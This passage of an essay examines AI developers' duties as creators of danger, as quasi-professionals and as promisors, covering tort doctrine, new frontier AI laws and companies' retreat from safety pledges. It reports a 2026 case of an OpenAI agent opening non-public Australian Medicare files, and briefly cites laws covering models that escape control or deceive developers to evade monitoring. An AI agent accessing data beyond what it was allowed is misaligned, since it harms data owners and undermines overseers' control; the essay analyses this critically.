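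Abraham and Kendrick reject the usual explanations. The driver's state of mind cannot be the reason, since the bystander may want the pedestrian dead and still owe him nothing. The reason also cannot be that the pedestrian would have lived without the driver's action, because he would also have lived if the bystander had reached out. Inaction can be a cause too, as everyone would agree if a guide let a blind man walk into traffic.

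The most popular explanation is that the danger would not have existed without the driver but would have been the same without the bystander. Abraham and Kendrick reply that this comparison depends on what we treat as the normal background. Courts once saw a landlord with faulty locks as a bystander to a burglar's crime against his tenants, but from the 1970s they increasingly held that he must take reasonable care to protect them. The facts were much the same, but judges had stopped treating unsafe buildings as part of the background.

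Abraham and Kendrick conclude that section 39 of the Restatement adds nothing to the ordinary duty of care. The Restatement illustrates the rule with a golfer, Arnold, who checks that the course is clear and hits his ball. Another man then steps out from behind a tree, and Arnold has to take reasonable care, presumably by shouting. Abraham and Kendrick see no difference between Arnold and a careful driver who has to brake. If they are right, Douglas can fill the gap in her argument by treating a technology's development, release and use as a single course of conduct. A company that ignores a danger discovered after release would then be negligent in the ordinary way.

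Much of this disagreement is about labels. Everyone may have a general duty to control the dangers they create, but in practice that duty requires action only from those who have created one.

Abraham and Kendrick also offer a good reason for the difference. The law excuses bystanders to protect their liberty, because a person minding his own business should not have to serve somebody else's needs. But people can give up that liberty through innocent conduct, which Abraham and Kendrick call "feasance". It includes creating a risk without negligence, and training a powerful model would be a clear example.

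This reason is stronger in law than in morals. Morally, the bystander must save the pedestrian if he can do it by stretching out an arm. So the driver's duty cannot come entirely from having created the danger, but having created it can affect how much she must give up. Few people would blame a bystander for refusing to break his own leg to save the pedestrian, but the driver should wreck her car against a wall if that is the only way to avoid killing him. Similarly, an outsider who discovers a flaw in a company's model owes a warning, which takes little effort, while the company may have to withdraw a product that earns it billions.

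### Innocent creation

Under Miller's case and section 39, a company that creates a danger has a duty even if it did everything properly, because the duty concerns what the creator does next. The first Restatement, published in 1934, covered people who learn of a danger through "a change of circumstances or fuller knowledge". In an example that Engstrom adapts from it, a man lends his neighbour a car that he reasonably believes is sound, and hears that evening that the brakes are sluggish. He did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he must now tell the neighbour.

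German courts are less willing to impose duties on people who create a danger innocently. They generally require that the earlier conduct broke a duty, so a motorist who obeyed every rule and hit a careless pedestrian has only a bystander's duty to help. But Germany's Federal Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in a 1990 case about a leather spray. Customers had reported breathing trouble after using the spray, but nobody had identified the harmful ingredient, and the managers decided against a recall. The court held that they had a duty to recall it because the product had put users in a legally disapproved danger, even if the managers were not to blame when they sold it. For makers of dangerous products, the German position is closer to the English and American one than the general rule suggests.

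If innocent creation can give rise to duties, it is hard to say who has them, because many people contribute innocently to any technology. The philosopher David Archard's account of parenthood, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, faces a similar problem. He holds that people who cause a child to exist must ensure that somebody looks after it. But a landlord who rents a couple the flat where they conceive a child also helps cause it to exist, and surely has no duty to raise it. Archard accepts that anyone who bases parental duties on causation must specify which contributions count. For frontier AI, the developer that trains a model and decides whether to release it is a much better candidate for such duties than the university that taught its engineers. Chip suppliers are a less clear case.

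Archard also distinguishes parents' duty to ensure that their child is cared for from a duty to provide that care themselves. They can meet the first duty by finding adoptive parents. The distinction gives some substance to Michael Atiyah's comparison between making discoveries and having children. A company that could not control its own model might meet its duty by handing the model to a more competent body, but only if such a body existed and agreed to take it.

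### Misuse by other people

The landlord cases suggest that a developer cannot always defend itself by saying that the criminal who used its model to plan an attack created the danger. A landlord is still answerable for the lock even though the burglar chose his crime freely. American courts disagree about when a business must guard its customers against crime. Some require it to know that a particular attack is imminent, and others look for similar earlier incidents. California's courts weigh how foreseeable the harm was against the burden of preventing it. A developer that had seen a user planning an attack would have a duty under almost any of these standards, and one that had only a general worry about misuse would have one under the broader standards.

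Section 39 limits the creator's duty to characteristic risks. In one of its illustrations, Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike, upset by his team's defeat, falls down the stairs. Bill has no duty under the rule to help Mike, because falling is not a characteristic risk of taking a friend to a game. Abraham and Kendrick think this limit has no content. When conduct was negligent, a court can ask which risks made it negligent. It can't ask this about innocent conduct, so "characteristic" just means whatever risks the court has decided to include.

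That criticism of the rule is fair in general, but it matters less for frontier developers that test their models for particular dangerous capabilities, because a company can hardly call a risk uncharacteristic after designing a test for it. This might tempt a company not to test, but the older American wording would give it little protection, because it extended the duty to dangers that the creator "should realize" exist.

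### Dangers that cannot be recalled

Arnold cannot call back his golf ball. Similarly, a company can switch off a model that it runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall one after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because other people can copy and run them. It can still warn people, explain what it knows about the danger and help to build defences.

Lord Diplock limited the duty to steps within the creator's power. Taken alone, this limit would oddly allow a driver who had removed her own brakes to plead that she could not stop. Similarly, a company that made its release irreversible would owe less afterwards than one that had kept control.

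The answer is to look at the earlier decision to publish. Losing the ability to correct a mistake makes a release riskier, so the company has to weigh that loss beforehand. Most of this obligation follows from the ordinary duties Douglas describes. She notes that outsiders may be able to regulate a technology but have much less control over knowledge once it is public, while scientists can still choose which research to pursue and how to present it. A duty to clean up afterwards is worthless for a danger that could kill everyone, so the creator's duty matters only while somebody still controls the danger, including the period after a company has trained a model but before it releases it.

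### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists believe that the right action is whichever has the best consequences. They can accept nearly everything above as useful rules while denying that having created a danger matters in itself. On their view, everyone has the same basic duty to do the most good, and people ought to do different things because they differ in what they know and can do. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended duties to friends and family in this way.

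The reply is more persuasive when applied to creators than to friends. A creator usually learns of the danger first and understands best how to control it. If everyone knows that the creator must act, fewer people will wait for someone else to do so, and companies that expect to have to control the dangers they create have a reason to create fewer. These benefits would justify a firm rule that creators must act, even if creating a danger did not matter morally in itself.

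The two views have different implications when someone else is better placed to deal with the danger, or when the creator could do more good elsewhere. Suppose a company's safety team can prevent either ten deaths from its own model or eleven from a competitor's. A consequentialist would have the team work on the competitor's model. Someone who thinks creation matters in itself would say the company has a further reason to deal with its own model first, though a large enough difference in numbers could outweigh that reason.

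Friendship seems to justify saving a friend rather than a slightly larger number of strangers. It is less obvious that a company may let one more person die to avoid causing the deaths itself, and a critic could fairly accuse it of keeping its hands clean. But a company that leaves its own product to kill ten people has done something to them that it has not done to its competitor's victims. The ten could complain that the company put them in danger and then went to help somebody else.

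The consequentialist reply therefore casts doubt on how much weight a creator's special obligation has when it conflicts with saving more lives. A developer still has no excuse for ignoring its own model, because in ordinary conditions the useful rule and the special obligation require the same conduct.

### OpenAI and the Medicare files

In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks with limited supervision, opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI delayed telling Australia.

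An outsider who discovered the access would also have had a duty to report it, because reporting took little effort and Australia could not respond to something it did not know about. That part of OpenAI's duty was therefore general. But an outsider could reasonably have stopped after sending a message. OpenAI had to come forward without waiting for somebody else to do so, find out what its agent had done, preserve the records and help limit any damage, even if this did some harm to its business and reputation.

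The legal rules fit the case imperfectly, because Section 39 concerns physical harm and Miller's crime was damage to property, while the obvious danger here was to the confidentiality of information. The moral reason behind the rules still applies. A warning can't undo what someone has already read, but an early one lets the owner of the files check what else is exposed and prevent further access.

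Under Lord Diplock's principle, a creator's responsibility begins when the creator becomes aware of the danger. OpenAI's delay therefore runs from when it learned of the access to when it told Australia, and any earlier failure to notice what the agent was doing is a separate fault. Whether the delay was too long depends partly on what the company did in the meantime. Ziff discusses a 1910 case in which a farmer found a dog caught in a trap he had set for vermin. He went to ask whether it belonged to a neighbour, returned to his chores and only then told the police, who released the dog about two hours after he had found it. The judges who allowed the appeal held that he could be guilty of cruelty for the delay, although he had never meant to catch a dog. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could justify taking some time to confirm which files its agent had opened, but not holding back a first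 warning until it had a complete account or the news was less embarrassing.

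## Do AI developers have professional duties, as doctors and engineers do?

A creator's duty depends on something the creator has done, but a surgeon has a duty to patients whose injuries she did not cause, because treating the injured is her job. If building frontier AI is a job of that kind, a developer owes more than other people do from the day it starts work, before any of its models has endangered anyone.

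### How a position can bind its holder

The philosopher Michael Hardimon gave the best-known account of such duties in "Role Obligations" (1994). He defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, takes its content from the role's function and gets its force from the role (quoted in Simmons 2000, *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*). For example, a bus driver must keep her passengers safe because the function of her role is to carry people safely.

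Hardimon thought that the voluntarist view, which bases role duties only on promises and contracts, left out the duties of roles people never agreed to take on, such as sister or citizen. His test for such roles was whether the holder would accept the role on reflection. Even in a chosen job, he thought, the contract only partly explains why people do their duty, since a good judge also acts as she does because she thinks of herself as a judge. Simmons replies by defending a version of the voluntarist view. He argues that an institution cannot create a moral duty merely by assigning someone a task, and that the duty needs a justification from outside the institution, such as that person's consent.

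Moreau's view in *Morality and Role Obligations* is closer to Hardimon's. She argues that many roles bind people in ways that do not reflect their choices, and that even an unjust institution can sometimes create real duties. She also observes that some duties are so central to a role that nobody can deny them and keep the role. For example, an officer who ignores his soldiers' safety has stopped functioning as their commander.

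This dispute matters less for companies than for sisters, because companies choose to enter the AI business. It is harder to say what duties they accept by entering. A new doctor takes on duties whose main points have been known for centuries. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, nobody had written down what a frontier developer must do, and accepting a role with no defined duties commits a company to very little. Hardimon's appeal to a role's function helps only if people agree on the function. If a frontier developer exists to sell useful software, its role adds little to the duties every company has. If it exists to bring a dangerous technology safely into the world, as several developers claim, then a developer that neglects safety fails in its role, like the officer who neglects his soldiers.

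Peter Cane, with public offices in mind, traces role responsibility to authority and power rather than to the holder's capacities. On this view, a government minister answers for the mistakes of officials she has never met, and doing her best may not be enough. A frontier developer has power, but nobody appointed it. If Cane's account extends to companies, the developer's role will remain incomplete until a public body authorises the work and sets out what it expects in return.

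### The marks of a profession

Writers on the professions usually identify them by shared training, a licence, a code of ethics, a way of disciplining members and a public good that the work serves.

Doctors and engineers take accredited degrees, but no body accredits a course in training frontier models. Many AI researchers hold doctorates, in subjects ranging from physics to linguistics. Companies treat much of what a course in training frontier models would have to teach as a trade secret. AI researchers don't need a licence either. The American council that sets engineers' licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. But a licence cannot be essential to a profession, since most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, and people still regard them as engineers.

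Engineering and computing both have codes of ethics. The first canon of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount", so an employer's orders cannot override that duty. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for people who work in computing, similarly makes the public good the central concern of all professional computing work. It also demands "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as people use it, "or it should not be deployed".

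Frontier developers often admit that they cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, so the ACM's rule fits them well. But it would block few releases, because most of these companies keep testing their models after release. It also does little about dangers that arise inside a company before it deploys a model. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but he would keep his job because AI companies do not require membership, whereas a doctor who loses her licence has to stop practising.

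OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and other developers make comparable claims to serve a public good. Michael Davis, a philosopher of engineering ethics, defines a profession as people in one occupation who voluntarily organise to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal, beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality require. His definition doesn't mention licences, but it does require members to serve the ideal together under a shared standard, which several companies with separate mission statements do not have.

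Davis's "Thinking Like an Engineer" (1991) uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to explain why the shared standard matters. The night before the launch in January 1986, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the company that made the booster rockets, opposed launching because of the cold. His superior told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and seven astronauts died. On Davis's account, a code is an agreement among engineers that lets each refuse such a request, knowing that any other engineer would have to refuse it too. Anyone who uses the title of engineer benefits when others keep the agreement, so it is unfair to break it. An AI researcher under the same pressure has no such agreement to rely on.

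In 2011 Davis asked in *Communications of the ACM* whether software engineering would ever be engineering. He thought the name did not settle the question, because engineers share a discipline and a course of training that most software developers lack. By that standard, AI development is further from engineering than ordinary software development is.

AI development is therefore not yet a profession, but its practitioners still have some of the duties that professionals have. Courts commonly hold people who present themselves as doctors to a doctor's standard of care, even if they have no qualifications. Professional codes bind individuals, but frontier developers are firms, so nuclear operators and airlines are closer comparisons than doctors and engineers. These companies have safety duties because of what they operate, regardless of their staff's training.

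### Can a role lower what a company owes?

A role can also protect its holder from responsibility. In *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*, Ludwig (2025) calls this effect a shelter, and calls the opposite effect, where a role adds responsibility, a magnet. The defence lawyer in Douglas's example has a shelter, but it has limits. For example, the American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to break a client's confidence to prevent a reasonably certain death.

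A developer might similarly justify itself by saying that it serves its shareholders. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of this view in 1970, arguing that executives should make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom, and leave social aims to government. Even on this view, executives must respect ethical custom. Friedman's division of labour, like Teller's, also works only if the government has the knowledge and power to do its part. Penalties after the event are a poor substitute when the harm might leave nobody alive to impose them.

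Managers act on behalf of shareholders, who cannot give them a permission that the shareholders themselves lack, and better government would not change this. If a man may not risk his neighbours' lives for money, he may not hire a manager to do it for him. Acting for shareholders is an even weaker excuse at Anthropic and OpenAI, which run their businesses as public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh the interests of people the company affects.

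Other developers may say that they only build the tool and that users decide what to do with it. American law accepts a similar argument from drug companies, which can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctors who prescribe the drug. This works because doctors are trained to understand the warning and can lose their licences, and because a regulator has already reviewed the drug. The manufacturer must still test the drug and disclose what it finds.

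A hospital that uses a diagnostic model under the supervision of its own doctors might take over part of the developer's duty in the same way. But no trained person stands between a chatbot and a member of the public who asks it about pathogens. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and cut users off, which a hammer maker cannot do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should likewise answer for misuse by others.

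### How legislators are defining the role

Moreau notes that a role's moral duties often go further than its legal ones. Legislation can still give a role public recognition and settled duties. The role of frontier AI developer has lacked both, but lawmakers in Europe and three American states have begun to provide them.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

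California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) define catastrophic risk almost identically. Under both, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

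Large developers in both states must publish a framework on how they assess and reduce these risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The ACM's rule about deployment doesn't cover those internal risks. Illinois has adopted much the same scheme. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard.

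| Law | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
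| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft's *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold.

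The state laws let companies decide most of what their role requires. New York can penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, but a company that promises little can easily comply. The version that New York's governor signed in December 2025 went further, barring large developers from releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That came close to the engineers' rule that public safety is paramount. Legislators then replaced the whole text with one focused on transparency, which the governor signed in March 2026. The new version, like California's, recognises that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but only in its opening findings, which impose no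 duty.

New York has also created something like a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The state opened a portal for these registrations on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. Registration gives the developer a publicly recognised position, which partly provides the authority that Cane's account requires. But a company only has to supply information to register, whereas a doctor must prove her competence to be licensed.

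Illinois law comes closer to professional discipline by requiring large developers to pay for an annual independent audit from 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and that the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

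The legal duty to report incidents is much narrower than the moral one. In California and New York, an incident generally counts as critical only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. These laws probably would not have required OpenAI to report that its agent had opened Australia's Medicare files, but the company still owed Australia a prompt warning. New York's act expressly leaves developers' other legal duties in place, so a company that complies with it has not necessarily done everything the law requires.

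Congress could still change developers' legal duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that no federal statute overrides the state laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand.

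### Is safety documentation already standard practice?

New York and Illinois do not let victims sue under their acts, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, under which a court decides how much care was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that negligence law already requires a good deal from frontier developers.

Kierans and colleagues start their argument from a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court found the owners at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. Kierans and colleagues infer that courts may judge a developer by reasonable practice even if the whole industry does less.

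To find out what is reasonable, Kierans and colleagues turn to the voluntary risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests that developers plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Several companies had also pledged to work with the framework. Kierans and colleagues conclude that "the accepted standard of practice" is to document tests and safety measures throughout development and to have a plan for halting. A company without such a plan would be liable for any damage that resulted from not having one.

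They admit that many frontier developers appear to have no such plan. So "accepted" is the wrong word, since the tugboat case shows that courts can demand more than accepted practice. Their claim is more convincing if it means that a reasonable developer would keep these records and have this plan. A court could treat NIST's guidance as evidence for that, but would not have to follow it.

The claim about documentation has become stronger since it was made. In September 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made it "an industry best practice" to publish safety frameworks, and then required large developers to do so. The claim about halting still depends mainly on NIST's suggestion. Writing a plan is as cheap as fitting a radio, but carrying it out could cost a company billions. A victim would also have to show that a proper plan would have prevented the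 harm.

Kierans and colleagues also recognise that paperwork can conceal a danger. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that people had strategically overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while complying with formal procedures. A developer could likewise publish every required document without asking whether its model was safe to release.

AI developers might do better in court if they belonged to a profession. American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do, and have been much less willing to second-guess the customs of a profession than those of ordinary businesses, such as tugboat owners. To get the same deference, developers would first need an organised profession with customs worth deferring to.

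## Are developers bound by the safety promises they have made?

Philosophers disagree about whether holding a role or creating a danger gives someone special obligations, but nearly all, including strict voluntarists, accept that making a promise does. A frontier developer could therefore reject every argument about creators and professions and still owe the public what it had promised.

### What a promise needs

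A promise must be definite enough for people to tell whether the speaker has kept it. It also needs a promisee, a person or group who has a claim on the speaker and can release the speaker from it. Finally, it needs uptake, meaning that the promisee recognises the promise and does not turn it down. A man who tells himself he will give up smoking has formed an intention but has not made a promise to anyone.

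A pledge on a company's website is meant to benefit the public, but the public has no spokesman who could accept it or release the company from it. How much this matters depends on why promises bind people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the answers into four groups. Normative power theorists think people can bind themselves simply by promising. Conventionalists think promising is a social practice, and anyone who uses it must follow its rules. A promise to everybody fits either view reasonably well. Expectation theorists think the duty comes from leading other people to count on something, so for them it matters whether anybody believed the company. Joint commitment theorists think the promisor and promisee commit themselves together, which is hard to reconcile with a web page that most of the public has never read.

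Many people never believed that AI companies would put safety before profit. On a simple expectation view, their disbelief would release the companies from their promises. That seems wrong, because a notorious liar who promises to repay a loan still owes the money. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that theorists have been too quick to require that the promisee believe the promisor will keep the promise. If she is right, a company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that its critics never trusted it.

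### Undertakings to protect people

American courts usually require more than a promise before they impose liability. They do have a rule for people who take on a protective task, section 324A of the second Restatement of Torts, which an Indiana court quotes in *Light v. NIPSCO*. It applies to anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide services to another that he should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If he carries out the task carelessly, he is liable for the resulting physical harm, provided that his carelessness increased the risk, he had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person, or somebody relied on him. A firm that inspects a factory's lifts may therefore have to compensate an injured worker with whom it never had a contract.

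The Restatement leaves open whether a promise made for nothing in return counts as an undertaking if the speaker never starts to carry it out. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that no alcohol was allowed at a party in their house. A teenager who had allegedly been drinking there died, and his estate sued. The Illinois Supreme Court found no undertaking, because the parents had stated an intention but done nothing to act on it.

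A pledge to stop training in a future emergency resembles what those parents said, while a filter that a developer already runs is more like the lift inspections. Suppose a developer tells a government agency that it blocks requests for help with pathogens, the agency drops its own precautions, and the developer carelessly lets the filter lapse. The victims of an attack would then have an argument under section 324A, though a weaker one if the developer had only made a general announcement. In *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, a Kansas court held that a state agency owed its duty to investigate child abuse to the public at large, not to individuals, but that it could take on a duty to a particular person by an act or agreement.

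Developers may be morally bound by their safety promises even if the law doesn't enforce them. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat and never turns up has broken a promise, whether or not a court would enforce it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

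OpenAI also encouraged people to rely on this clause. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. A company that describes a clause as a safeguard for the public can't easily maintain later that nobody was meant to depend on it.

Outsiders can hardly prove that OpenAI has broken this promise, because its terms let OpenAI decide whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI. That discretion has limits, though. A man who promises to lend his car if the roads are safe has to check the roads, and OpenAI would likewise break its word if it never seriously considered whether a competitor met the conditions.

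In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* that he expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not mention stepping aside (Altman, 2026). Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since Altman did not repeal the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June. He did promise that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change. By that standard, the company owes the public a plain statement of whether the 2018 clause still holds.

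### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, jointly made the promises recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks below them, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

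These commitments have a clearer promisee than OpenAI's Charter, because the British and South Korean governments announced them and could hold the companies to them. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, described them as promises to both governments "as well as the public at large". It found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully delivered what they promised. xAI had published only a draft, and then missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). Four more companies had joined by then, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework.

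It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework than to judge what the framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would take such steps "as appropriate".

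A low score does not mean that a company broke a promise, because the signatories in Seoul never promised to meet the nuclear industry's standards. But they did agree that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined their thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions. These companies fell short of what they had signed and made it harder for anyone to detect whether they were breaking their other commitments.

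The signatories also said that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, and paragraph IV contains the sentence about not developing a model at all. Read literally, this lets a company revise even that sentence, but only if it publicly explains why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. On this reading, those companies broke the requirement to explain changes publicly, which was the one part of the agreement not open to revision.

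### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made its own pledge before Seoul, and it was the most specific of the promises discussed here. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. A year later it referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

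Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, including a review of the company's first year under it. The company admitted to finishing one set of tests three days late and to omitting from others some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust, since it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks (*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2025).

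Anthropic also changed the safeguards themselves. In May 2025, shortly before first releasing a model under its third level of protection, it narrowed that level so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main dangers did not depend on one. That may be correct, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company relaxed a requirement because it learned something or because it was about to fall short.

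Then, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge itself. In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated the measures it would take regardless of others from those it thought the whole industry should take, and wrote of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments", and regular risk reports on its models, with outsiders reviewing some of the reports.

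The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that company frameworks have "weak teeth". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and is not neutral, but an independent panel did the judging and still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

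### May a company take back a promise to the public?

Anthropic mainly argues that the pledge would have defeated its own purpose. If one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the less careful developers would set the pace, and those that stopped would lose their chance to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

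This kind of excuse has an old precedent in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates says that a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend should not return them if the friend has gone mad. A promisor may be right to break a promise if keeping it would hurt the person it was meant to help. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people do not think a promise lapses merely because breaking it would do slightly more good. If Anthropic's prediction is correct, the harm it describes would be far more than slight. However, the prediction is uncertain, and Anthropic earns more if it does not have to stop.

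The timing also weakens the excuse. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before keeping it would have harmed anyone. Both companies had also foreseen competition. OpenAI had written about a race in 2018, and Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version also let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Someone who foresaw a difficulty and wrote an exception for it has a weak case for dropping the whole promise because of it.

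Anthropic can reply that giving notice early is fairer than backing out during a crisis, when people have no time to make other arrangements. This seems right, and the company gave its reasons publicly. Early notice reduces the harm to people who relied on the pledge, but it does not give them what they were promised.

Another defence is that Anthropic always called the policy a "living document", so it promised only to follow the version in force and to publish any changes. But a power to amend normally has limits. A tenant who agrees that the landlord may revise the house rules has not agreed to let the landlord double the rent. If Anthropic was free to amend even the policy's central pledge, then that pledge was closer to a statement of present intentions, and the company should not have called it a commitment.

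Critics can add that the public never released the company, which is true, but the public has no means of releasing anybody. If release required the consent of everyone on Earth, a developer could never drop even a foolish pledge. A better test is whether the company sought agreement from anyone who could reasonably speak for the people it had promised to protect. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees come closer to representing the public than the board does, but Anthropic created the trust, and its policy gives the trustees no veto over changes. No government had to agree to the changes either.

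Other people had also acted on these promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union. Legislators who saw companies promising to pause had less reason to require it by law. California fines developers only for breaching their current frameworks, so the law offers no remedy for a pledge a company has removed. A company that gained goodwill, recruits and lighter regulation from a promise owes more than an explanation when it withdraws that promise. It should at least support a law requiring every developer to do what the company no longer promises to do alone.

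### Promises that depend on rivals

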